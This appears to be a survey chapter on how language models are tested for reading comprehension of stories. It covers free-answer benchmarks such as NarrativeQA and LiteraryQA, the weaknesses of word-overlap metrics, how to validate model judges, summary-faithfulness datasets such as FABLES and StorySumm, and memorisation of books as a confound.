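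The scores from 2008 to 2022 are out of date. Judging by its results on QuALITY, GPT-5.5 would probably fill most well-made gaps in a 21-sentence passage correctly, and many of its errors might come from gaps with several good answers. Models like this have probably seen the Gutenberg books, the study guides and the *Friends* scripts during training. Researchers use missing names to find out which books a model has memorised. Of the tests described here, TVShowGuess would be the most useful to repeat, using a series that first aired after the model's training data was collected.

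## Questions answered in free text, and how answers are scored

In a free-answer item, the reader writes the answer and has no options to eliminate. The question can be about anything from a character's name to the outcome of a whole novel. Scoring is hard because a correct answer may use different words from the reference answer. For years, test makers mostly used programs that count the words the two answers share, and these programs often score answers incorrectly.

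### NarrativeQA: books, film scripts and their summaries

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. They collected books from Project Gutenberg and film scripts from the web, in about equal numbers, and matched each with its plot summary on Wikipedia. People checked the matches because a film and the book it is based on often share a title. The final set has almost 1,600 stories, which average about 60,000 tokens, with summaries averaging about 650.

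Crowd workers read a summary, but not the story, and wrote ten questions with answers on a website that prevented them from copying text. Other workers then answered the same questions from the summary, which gave each question a second reference answer. They judged only 2.3 percent of the questions unanswerable. The dataset has 46,765 questions, about 30 per story. The reference answers average fewer than five tokens. About 44 percent appear word for word in the summary and 30 percent in the story, so a program that can only copy from the story can't match most of them exactly.

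NarrativeQA has two settings. In the summary setting, the model gets the summary that the question writers used. In the full-story setting, it gets the book or script instead. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary states that Dana has had a son called Oscar. In the script, a man makes faces at a baby in a buggy and compliments Dana on her good-looking kid, so the reader has to infer the relationship. Another question is which fatal injury Jacob suffers in *Jacob's Ladder*. Somebody stabs him with a bayonet early in the script, but only the ending makes clear that he died of the wound.

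The table compares the two settings by ROUGE-L, which measures words shared in the same order. FairytaleQA also uses this measure. Mou, Yang and colleagues built the BART systems for *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), and the other scores are from Kočiský's team.

| Reader | Summary | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sees only the question (2017) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
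| Program that copies a span of text (2017) | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Attention Sum Reader, a neural network (2017) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BART systems (2021) | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.57 | Not tested |

With the full story, the best program of 2017 barely beat one that was given no text. The copying program did especially badly, probably because the questions and answers use the vocabulary of the summaries, which differs from the stories' vocabulary. These systems couldn't process a whole book, so they read only passages that a search program selected. When Mou's team let the search program use the reference answer as well as the question, their score rose from 0.29 to 0.39, so poor searching explains part of the gap between the settings.

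As with FairytaleQA, the human score is too low because it compares one person's answer with another's, whereas a model's answer can match either of two references. BART's 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that it understood the summaries better than people did. Kočiský's team also tested a program that was given the reference answer and copied the most similar words from the summary, and it scored only 0.60.

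### Results that cover only the summaries

A NarrativeQA score may be based on summaries rather than the full books and film scripts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) used only the summaries. It sampled one question per story to save money and scored the answers by F1, another measure of shared words. *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019) also used the summaries, as earlier studies had done. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) used the full texts, which average about 70,600 words for the books in the test set and 30,000 for the film scripts.

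A 650-token summary is about as long as a short news article, so answering from it tests local reading, even when the question is about the whole plot. Anyone who cites a NarrativeQA score should therefore report the metric, the number of questions, and whether the model answered from the summary or the full story.

### Mostly events, by one count

Kočiský's team sorted 300 questions by the kind of answer they call for. About 31 percent ask for a person, 25 percent for a description, 10 percent for a location, 9 percent for a reason and only 4 percent for an event.

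Mou's team sorted 1,000 questions by what a reader has to understand to answer them, and their results were very different. The table gives the scores for their best BART-based system in the full-story setting.

| What the question is about | Example | Share | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between people or things | What is the name of Mortimer Treginnis' sister? | 11.0% | 0.40 |
| Attribute of a person or thing | How old is Conan? | 12.0% | 0.34 |
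| Person, place or thing in an event | Where was Armitage discovered alive? | 28.3% | 0.27 |
| Attribute in an event | Where does Lady Dedlock believe Esther to be? | 3.4% | 0.26 |
| The action itself | What does Conan do to the Pictish village? | 1.8% | 0.30 |
| Cause of an event | Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor? | 12.6% | 0.23 |
| Order of events | What was Almayer doing when Mrs. Almayer snuck Nina away? | 12.6% | 0.28 |
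| Event within another event | What did Dain vow to come back and help Almayer with? | 15.4% | 0.23 |
| The book as a whole | Where did the majority of the story occur? | 2.9% | 0.23 |

About three quarters of NarrativeQA's questions involve an event, and 41 percent involve a relation between events or between an event and a state. In the sample from Mou's team, only 28 percent of the answers are events, since a question can involve an event without having one as its answer. For example, "Where was Armitage discovered alive?" requires understanding an event, but its answer is "Italy". Under the four story elements, this question would belong to setting, so the three-quarters figure overstates how much of NarrativeQA is about events in that narrower sense.

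Two annotators chose the same type for 88 percent of a sample of 150 questions. (Mou's team also give a kappa of 0.90, but kappa corrects for chance agreement and can't be higher than the raw figure, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.)

The low scores for questions about causes and about events within events suggest that these questions are hard, but the metric also lowers their scores. There are more ways to explain why Barabas is angry than to write a name, so a correct explanation will usually share fewer words with the reference answer. To remove the effect of searching, Mou's team tested BART on summaries. It scored 0.55 on questions with a verb in at least one reference answer, compared with 0.67 on all questions, but differences in wording may also explain part of that gap.

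### Why characters act: TellMeWhy

Fewer than 10 percent of NarrativeQA's questions begin with "why". TellMeWhy, a dataset that Yash Kumar Lal and colleagues released in 2021, consists entirely of such questions. It has more than 30,000 questions about why characters in short narratives did what they did, with free-text answers from crowd workers. For a third of the questions, the answer isn't in the story.

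The goat story gives Ilse's reason for breaking the window, that she could not open the barn, but not Jon's reason for mending it. Models from 2021 did much worse than people on TellMeWhy, especially on questions whose answers weren't in the story.

Lal's team thought automatic scoring was too limited for these answers, so they designed a standard procedure for human graders. Human grading is most needed when the story doesn't state the answer, because people who infer the same motive can't copy its wording from the story and may phrase it differently. But human grading costs money each time somebody tests a new model, which is why so many researchers instead count the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

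### Exact match, F1, ROUGE-L and METEOR

Suppose the question is "Why did Ilse break the window?" and the reference answer is "because she had no key". A scoring program first puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation. It can then compare an answer with the reference in several ways.

**Exact match** gives 1 if the answer and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise.

**Token F1** counts the words that the two have in common. Precision (P) is this number divided by the length of the answer, and recall (R) is the same number divided by the length of the reference. F1 combines them:

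F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

**ROUGE-L** uses the same formula but counts only the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. (Some versions give recall more weight, which makes no difference when P and R are equal.)

**METEOR** also accepts different forms of a word, such as "goat" and "goats", and synonyms. The original version from 2005 gives recall much more weight and then subtracts a penalty if the matching words are scattered. If m words match and they form c unbroken runs, the score is:

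METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5(c/m)³]

Here are the scores for five answers.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because she had no key | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| because she had no coat | No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| She had no key because Jon had taken it with him in the coat | Yes | 0 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Jon had taken the key | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
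| To free the goats | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer about the coat shares four of its five words with the reference, in the same order, so P and R are both 4/5 and the F1 and ROUGE-L scores are 0.80. The correct answer, "Jon had taken the key", shares only "had" and "key" with the reference, so it scores 0.40 on both measures, half the wrong answer's score. (Some programs also delete articles, which would raise its F1 to 0.44.)

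The longest answer is the most informative, but each extra word lowers its F1 and ROUGE-L scores. METEOR emphasises recall, so it penalises length less and scores this answer slightly above the wrong one. "To free the goats" scores zero on every metric, although it states Ilse's purpose and is arguably the best answer.

F1 also ignores word order. If the reference were "Jon borrowed the coat from Ilse", then "Ilse borrowed the coat from Jon" would get an F1 of 1.00, although it reverses who did what. Its ROUGE-L score would be 0.67.

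More reference answers help because scoring programs usually use the reference that best matches the answer. With a second reference such as "to let the goats out", "To free the goats" would score an F1 of 0.67. But NarrativeQA's two references are often nearly the same. For a question about what happened to Anne's mother, they are "Dead" and "She is dead", and the answer "Anne's mother died when Anne was young" scores zero on exact match, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

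### LiteraryQA: cleaning up NarrativeQA

Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) suspected in *LiteraryQA* that low scores on NarrativeQA were due partly to these metrics and partly to faults in the dataset. They first reduced its test set.

| After removing | Stories left | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 355 | 10,557 |
| Film scripts | 177 | 5,350 |
| Plays | 157 | 4,777 |
| Texts that aren't narratives | 146 | 4,543 |
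| Books paired with the wrong summary | 138 | 4,223 |
| Duplicates and questions corrected twice over | 138 | 3,785 |

Most of the reduction came from dropping all scripts and plays, because the team wanted a uniform set of prose narratives, and not from quality problems. However, 8 of the 177 books had the wrong summaries, and nobody could be expected to answer their 320 questions from the book supplied. Earlier scores in the full-story setting usually include these questions.

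The team then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, compare the remaining questions and reference answers with the summaries and rewrite any that seemed faulty. It changed 1,608 of the 4,223 items (38 percent). Some of the mistakes were serious. One question asked why a new ship came from Liverpool, but the summary mentions a new crew. Another asked how a character called Zuleika chose to leave Oxford, and one of the reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students."

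Two authors checked 176 of the changed items. They judged at least 95 percent of the corrections sound when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65 percent when it had changed both, so they dropped all 308 items with changes to both. The 38 percent overstates how much of NarrativeQA was wrong, because many of the changes reworded acceptable text. For example, the model expanded "Aunt and uncle" into a 13-word sentence with both their names. A model that answers "aunt and uncle" would get an F1 of 0.38 against this new reference, although it would still score well against the other reference, "His aunt and uncle".

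Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to correct the references may also have favoured that model. Between the filtered and the corrected version, its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.217 to 0.253 and its exact matches from 1.2 to 4.3 percent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ROUGE-L hardly changed and exact matches fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. Claude may have written references in its own style, although the team treat the rising scores as a sign of cleaner data.

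### Which metrics agree with people?

To test the metrics, Bonomo's team had seven language models answer 500 of the LiteraryQA questions. Two of the authors graded every answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (the same as a reference answer or a faithful paraphrase of one), once with only the reference answers and once with the book's summary as well. The team then ranked the models by average grade and compared this human ranking with the ranking from each metric.

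They also tried three model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Prometheus 2 7B is a small open model trained for grading, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are larger commercial models. Each judge received the question, the references, the answer and the marking scheme, with or without the summary.

The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

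| Metric | Tau on LiteraryQA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| F1 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| BERTScore, which compares meanings with a neural network | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1, references only | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, references only | 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.81 |
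| Prometheus 2, references only | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with summary | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Prometheus 2 with summary | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

Seven models form only 21 pairs. A tau of 0.06 means that a metric puts about 11 of these pairs in the same order as people do, which is about what chance would give. METEOR gets about 15 right and Prometheus with the summary about 18. The confidence intervals are very wide, and those of METEOR and Prometheus with the summary overlap from 0.33 to 0.81, so the result doesn't show that the small judge is better than METEOR or than the two larger judges. The seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and a metric that can rank them may not distinguish between the much stronger models of late 2026.

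The rankings of individual models strengthen the case against ROUGE-L. It ranked NExtLong-8B first and Claude 3.5 Haiku second to last, while Prometheus ranked Claude first and NExtLong last. Answer length probably explains much of this disagreement, because F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all gave Claude lower scores when its answers were much longer or shorter than the references. METEOR's scores varied less with length, but it still ranked Claude sixth.

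All three judges did better with the summary, probably because it lets them accept a correct answer that neither reference mentions. But a summary leaves out parts of the story, which can lead a judge to penalize a correct answer. Under the marking scheme from Bonomo and colleagues, an answer loses a point for minor details that the references or summary can't confirm, and more for major ones. If a judge had only the summary "A woman rescues her goats from a flood after her brother leaves with the key" for the goat story, it might mark down an answer that mentions the coat, although the coat is in the story. The human graders used the same summaries, so their agreement with the judges wouldn't reveal this problem.

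Grades from a model judge still depend heavily on the source text. Prometheus gave five open models average grades of 2.8 to 3.2 when they had the whole book and 4.0 to 4.2 when they had the summary.

### How to validate a model judge

Model judges and word-overlap measures can score the same answers very differently. In one test from *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, Google's PaLM 2-L answered questions about NarrativeQA's books using a single passage found by keyword search. Its answers had a ROUGE-L of only 0.165, but a model judge gave them 43.5 percent on a strict rating and 55.3 percent on a lenient one. Newer benchmarks, including SagaScale and STAGE, also rely on model judges, so it matters whether the judges are right.

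A model that judges answers well on one benchmark may not do so on another. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) used models to grade retold stories on qualities such as logic and completeness. A 14-billion-parameter version of Prometheus had an average correlation of 0.30 with the median grade of three people. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.44, about the same as a typical person's agreement with the other two (0.40). The large model was clearly the better judge, the reverse of the order in LiteraryQA.

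The test maker should also decide whether the judge's scores will be used to compare systems or to assess individual answers. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, model judges agree closely with people when ranking systems that write stories, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Random scoring errors partly cancel out in an average over 500 answers, but a researcher who wants to know which questions a model got wrong has to rely on the individual scores.

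The usual check is to have experts grade some convenient answers, calculate their agreement with the judge and, if it is high enough, use only the judge from then on. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues against this. It recommends treating human grades as the real measurement and the judge's grades as cheap extra information, and planning in advance how many of each to collect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure, which would work as follows for a story benchmark:

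1. Write the judge's instructions and improve them on a set of answers reserved for this purpose.
2. Draw a random sample from the answers in the actual test, with a separate sample for each model if the models answered different questions. Fifteen human-graded answers are the bare minimum.
3. Have people grade the sample without seeing the judge's grades.
4. Compare the two sets of grades. If their squared correlation is below 0.2, use only the human grades, or improve the judge and test it again on new answers.
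5. Correct the judge's average for its bias, even if agreement is high.

For step 3, at least two people should grade each answer, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect between the judge and people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.71, and people agreed with one another at 0.76. Both figures could be much lower on questions about motives, where several answers may be acceptable, even if the judge is not at fault.

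Another option is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. It leaves out one human grader at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining graders about as well as the omitted grader does. The judge's winning rate is the share of graders it matches or beats, with a small allowance for being cheaper. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used this test on a judge that compared answers with references. On 120 questions, the judge won against two of three graders, a winning rate of 0.67, though a rate based on three people is a crude measure. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also used three annotators per answer, but tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from six question-answering benchmarks.

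The correction in step 5 uses a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average grade on all the answers, then adds the average human grade minus the average judge grade in the sample. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, or 80 percent. In a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 78 and people accept 70. The difference is −8 percentage points, so the corrected score is 72 percent.

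The judge and the human graders agree on 88 percent of this sample, with a kappa of 0.69. Many researchers would consider that good enough to stop using human graders, but the score they then reported would probably be about 8 points too high. The corrected score has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 9 points for the 100 human grades alone. Reaching the 7-point margin without the judge would take about 160 human grades.

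A random sample may contain few of the mistakes that matter most, so a separate set of invented answers is worth adding. For the goat story, these could include "because she had no coat", which a judge should reject despite its familiar wording, and "To free the goats", which it should accept. A judge that gets these wrong is probably still comparing words. The test maker should keep the invented answers out of the random sample because they would distort the correction.

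## Summaries as a test of reading

The question "Who had the key to the barn?" reveals that the key matters. A request for a summary contains no such hint, so the reader has to choose which events to keep and work out how they connect. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026) treats a summary as a trace of how its writer came to understand the story. If a summary of the goat story leaves out the key, its writer may not have seen why Ilse had to break the window.

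Judging a summary is harder than marking an answer, because good style can hide a mistake. Here is one summary of the goat story:

> Ilse's goats are locked in the barn, and the ferryman has gone off with the key in a borrowed coat. When the river rises, she smashes a window and sets them free. That night, her brother Jon mends the window for her.

And here is another:

> Jon had the key, it was in the coat. The coat was Ilse's, he borrowed it. The goats were in the barn and it was locked and the river came up, so Ilse broke the window and got them out. Jon found it later and he fixed it.

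The first summary reads much better. Someone who didn't know the story would understand all of it, but the second would leave them wondering what the key is for, what Jon found and what he fixed. However, the second summary is more factually accurate.

| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that are clear on their own | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Claims that agree with the story | 4 of 5 | 7 of 7 |

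The first summary's only false claim, that the ferryman had the key, also changes the meaning of the last sentence. It makes Jon's repair a favour to his sister, whereas in the story it is probably an apology. A score of 80 percent doesn't reflect this change.

### Summaries from study guides, fans and hired writers

Most test makers have used summaries that already existed. In *Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters*, Ladhak, Li and colleagues (2020) matched chapters of novels from Project Gutenberg with summaries from five study-guide websites. Other researchers call this dataset NovelChapters. Each chapter has two to five summaries, which show what different readers thought important. In one chapter of Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*, a husband tells his wife to come indoors and she refuses. One guide describes a battle of wills. Another reports only that he urges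 her to go to bed, but she is too exhilarated and stays in the hammock.

The summaries share about a third of their vocabulary with the chapters, compared with about two thirds for CNN/Daily Mail bullet points and their articles, so copying is a poor strategy. The best system of 2020, which copied whole sentences, scored 18.9 out of 100 when crowd workers checked how much of the guides' content appeared in its output.

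*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) used similar sources for 217 titles, including plays and short stories, and provided summaries of paragraphs, chapters and whole books. To make the paragraph summaries, a program paired each sentence of a chapter summary with a similar paragraph, so the sentence may mention events that are not in that paragraph.

Judges rated the fluency and coherence of machine summaries of paragraphs, chapters and books, but they rated relevance and factual accuracy only for the paragraph summaries, because reading the chapters and books would have taken too long. T5, a language model from 2019, scored 3.9 out of 5 for the coherence of its book summaries, but the judges didn't check whether the events in those summaries happened in the books.

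*SummScreen* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2021) pairs fans' transcripts of television episodes with recaps by fans or from Wikipedia. The recaps leave out more than half of the characters, and much of what they include is only implied in the dialogue. In an episode of *The Big Bang Theory*, Penny asks Leonard whether he told Sheldon that she wouldn't want to play a board game all day. He says yes. She asks whether he said it "out loud with words", and he says no. The recap reports that the women are tired of doing what the men want, which no character says in that exchange.

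SummScreen also shows how counting shared words can mislead. One of the team's programs searched the training data for the transcript most similar to the episode's and returned the recap of that other episode. On the more varied of the dataset's two parts, it averaged 18.6 on four measures of shared words, compared with 13.7 for a model that selected relevant lines and summarised them. It also did slightly better on measures of whether the right characters appeared, alone and in pairs. But when Chen's team compared the events with those in the real recap, they gave the retrieved recaps 1.6 out of 5 and the model's summaries 2.3.

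For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired 18 writers to read science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, many of which are also in QuALITY. For each story, one writer devised four questions that drew on several parts of the text, such as what a crime-prevention agency is and what it does. The fifth question was always "What is the plot of the story?" Four writers answered all five questions, writing 75 to 500 words per answer, then ranked one another's answers. Getting five answers from each reading kept the cost to about $6 per summary.

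Raters gave the writers' summaries 94 out of 100 for correctness and 89 for coverage of the relevant details. The best model, a version of BART that read only selected sentences, got 45 and 24. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 41.5, not far below the 46.6 for people. Wang's team thought the model scored higher for correctness than for coverage partly because its summaries were vague, and a summary with few details has fewer chances to be wrong. A test maker therefore needs to rate both correctness and coverage.

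| Dataset | Source text | Summaries | Average text | Average summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelChapters | Chapters | 8,088 | 5,165 words | 373 words |
| BookSum | Paragraphs | 146,532 | 160 tokens | 41 tokens |
| BookSum | Chapters | 12,630 | 5,102 tokens | 505 tokens |
| BookSum | Whole books | 405 | 112,885 tokens | 1,167 tokens |
| SummScreen | Episodes of 88 varied series | 4,348 | 7,605 tokens | 114 tokens |
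| SummScreen | Episodes of 10 soap operas | 22,503 | 6,421 tokens | 381 tokens |
| SQuALITY | Short stories | 2,000 | 5,199 tokens | 237 tokens |

Researchers were still using these datasets in 2025. *NexusSum* (2025) tested a summarising system on BookSum and SummScreen, and *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) used SummScreen and a larger version of SQuALITY with 127 stories.

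### Coherence without the book: BooookScore

A judge can assess coherence without reading the source text, so measuring it takes much less work than measuring accuracy. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) bought 100 books published within the past year, for which they could find no summaries online. GPT-4 couldn't process a whole book at once at the time, so they had it summarise each book in sections. They used two methods on every book, both summarising the sections separately and merging the results, and reading the sections in order while updating a single summary.

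Four experienced proofreaders read only the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about each one. Chang's team sorted the 1,193 passages into eight types.

| Problem | Example of a question | Per 100 sentences, merging | Per 100 sentences, updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail about a person or thing | Who is this mysterious man? | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Missing detail about an event | What happened to Caeli? | 2.3 | 4.3 |
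| Missing reason | Why would Callista know something about the investigation? | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump | Why the shift to Thea's perspective? | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Repetition | Why does the same information appear twice? | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant detail | What is the significance of this incident? | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | How can a mother and son marry? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear language | Why "despite"? | 0.7 | 0.8 |

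To automate the process, the team gave GPT-4 these definitions and some examples, and had it look for problems in one sentence at a time. A summary's BooookScore is the share of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds no problems. People agreed with 78 percent of the problems GPT-4 reported and with 80 percent of those the proofreaders reported. Nobody measured how many problems both missed.

With merging, Claude 2 scored 91.1 in 2023, GPT-4 89.1 and the small open model LLaMA 2 72.4. These scores don't depend on whether the summary is true or complete. The first goat summary, with its ferryman, would probably get a perfect score. A version of Claude 2 that read 88,000 tokens at a time scored above 90, yet its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, left out the first generation.

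### Checking each claim: FABLES

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) measured faithfulness, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source. To avoid paying people to read whole novels, the team recruited 14 annotators who had already read recent ones for pleasure. They bought 26 of these books, published in 2023 or 2024, and had five models summarise them. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims that each made sense alone. A reader of the book labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and looked for evidence in the text. The annotation cost $40 per summary.

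Readers accepted 91 percent of the claims in summaries by Claude 3 Opus, 78 percent for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69 percent for Mixtral, an open model. The models wrote these summaries in February 2024, and newer models may well do better.

Kim's team classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39 percent misdescribed the state of a character or relationship. In one example, a man is pressured to join the family business, but in the book his father bribes people to get him his dream job. Another 32 percent got an event wrong, and 11 percent got a cause wrong. In one causal error, an abusive former boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the killings are meticulous, but in the book he is suspected because of his abuse. Half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, so a judge could not just look for a sentence that contradicted them.

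Checking claims can't reveal what a summary has left out, but readers also gave general comments. In these, they complained of important omissions in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85 percent of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Missing events were a common complaint for every model.

The study also tried replacing the readers with a model judge. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, reached an F1 of only 0.58 at finding unfaithful claims in summaries of seven of the books. Judges given only passages retrieved by keyword search reached 0.25. Claude 3 Opus found none of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries, although there were very few.

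### Errors that careful readers miss: StorySumm

FABLES relies on its readers' judgement, but readers can miss errors too. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied this in *STORYSUMM*, using 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most less than a page long, and 96 summaries by GPT and Claude models. Three annotators marked each summary sentence as faithful or not. Their agreement was almost perfect (Fleiss's kappa 0.85), and by majority vote, 64 percent of the summaries had no errors.

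The team then checked the summaries in two more ways. Three of the researchers reviewed them and discussed every disagreement. GPT-4 also listed possible errors, and three new annotators decided which were real. The second method found the most errors but also led the annotators to accept some that weren't real, so the researchers filtered the results. After they combined all three sets of labels, only 37.5 percent of the summaries were free of errors. The original annotators had found 35 of the 60 faulty summaries. Although they had agreed closely with one another, they had missed many of the same errors.

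All three methods caught the easy errors, which mostly concerned central events. In one story, the narrator pulls the trigger, but the summary says the narrator only contemplates suicide. The hard errors were often about small details or who did what. In another story, a man's husband insults a woman, but the summary says the man himself does it. Some of the hard errors came from misunderstanding a passage. When a narrator speaks to his dead mother, who was cruel to him, she answers with abuse, but three models described the conversation as fond or comforting.

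StorySumm tests methods of checking summaries, although Hamilton and colleagues list it among tests of plot. The best automatic method, taken from FABLES, used GPT-4 to judge each claim. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. It caught about half of the hard cases. The methods' estimates of the share of summaries that were faithful ranged from 18 to 97 percent. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the test maker reports how well the checking method works.

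Recording the kind of error also helps. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses a model judge to sort errors into added information, wrong people or things, wrong relations between them, and sentences with so many errors that they contradict the text. The ferryman would count as a wrong person. The judge must accept reasonable inferences, so a summary could mention Jon's guilt without penalty.

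### Which parts of a novel end up in the summary

In 2026, Hicke's team compared people and models by the chapters their summaries drew on. They took 150 out-of-copyright novels and their Wikipedia plot summaries, and had nine models summarise each novel, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, matched every summary sentence to the chapters it described. On four novels, its matches had an F1 of 80 percent against those of two experts, so small differences in the results could be due to matching errors.

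The table gives averages over prompts with and without the text.

| Writer | Chapters not covered | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position in the novel (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia contributors | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 6% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 43% | 19% | 0.55 |

The largest models covered about as many chapters as people did, but most models' summaries focused more on the ending. GPT-5.4's sentences peaked sharply in the last part of the book, whereas people spread theirs fairly evenly. This peak barely shows in the average difference, which is only 0.03 of a novel, or about one chapter out of 32. Kim's team had noticed the same emphasis on the ending in Claude 3 Opus two years earlier.

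A preference for endings isn't necessarily a failure of reading, because the ending usually contains the resolution. However, the preference was stronger when the models were given the full text, which suggests that it is related to how they process long texts. Hicke's team examined the internals of Qwen 3.5 (9B), a small model, to see which chapter it gave the most weight while writing each sentence. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the sentence described that chapter at least 86 percent of the time. In *Rookwood*, which has 51, it did so at most 33 percent of the time. The number of chapters can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did rather badly on *Kim*, which has only 15.

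When the models were given only a title, about three quarters of the sentences they wrote still matched a chapter. A good summary of a famous novel may therefore depend a lot on memory, which would make it a poorer test of reading.

### Is it a test of reading or of writing?

Sang and colleagues object that summarising does not test reading comprehension alone, because composing a long text takes other skills. For example, LED, one of the models tested on SQuALITY in 2022, could take in an entire story but tended to repeat one sentence over and over, so its summaries are little evidence of what it had understood.

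Scoring facts separately from style removes much of this problem. The second goat summary gets full marks for its facts, even though it is badly written. With current models, the greater danger is that fluent prose hides poor reading, and checking the facts guards against that too.

Factual errors can't always be told apart from wording errors. In one StorySumm item, the narrator is a man and the summary switches between "he" and "she". The annotators counted this as a factual error, although a model could have identified the narrator's sex correctly and still made the slip while writing. Omissions are even harder to interpret, since a writer who leaves out a detail may have missed its importance or may just be saving space.

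One remedy is to ask the model direct questions about whatever its summary got wrong or left out. If a model that blamed the ferryman answers "Jon" when asked who had the key, it could get the fact from the story but didn't use it in the summary. If it answers "the ferryman", it probably misread the story. The question gives a hint, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had noticed the key the first time. SQuALITY and QuALITY allow a similar comparison on a larger scale, because a model can summarise a story for SQuALITY and answer multiple-choice questions about the same story from QuALITY.

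## Checking that the model has to read the story

Hicke's team tested models that could summarise much of a famous novel from its title and author. Such models can probably also answer questions about the novel without reading it, so their scores on a reading test would partly measure memory.

A model's training data may be contaminated with the book itself, plot summaries, study guides, reviews, fan discussions, and even the benchmark's own questions and answers. If the goat story were a classic, study guides would explain that Jon had the key and that he mended the window out of guilt, so a model that had seen only the guides could answer both the easiest and the hardest questions about it. Contamination may affect questions about motives the most, because people like to discuss motives.

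### How much of a book a model remembers

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. A passage counted as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent for each of the 50 tokens.

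Cooper's team also ran the test on four books from 2025, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, so good guessing can't explain the results for the older books.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49 percent of *The Alchemist* and 12.5 percent of *Beloved*, but less than 0.4 percent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it reproduced the whole of *Harry Potter* almost word for word. Most of the 200 books tested were closer to *Sandman Slim* in this respect. Models of similar size also differed widely. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, had memorised only 6 percent of *The Alchemist*. A test maker therefore has to check how much of each book each model has memorised.

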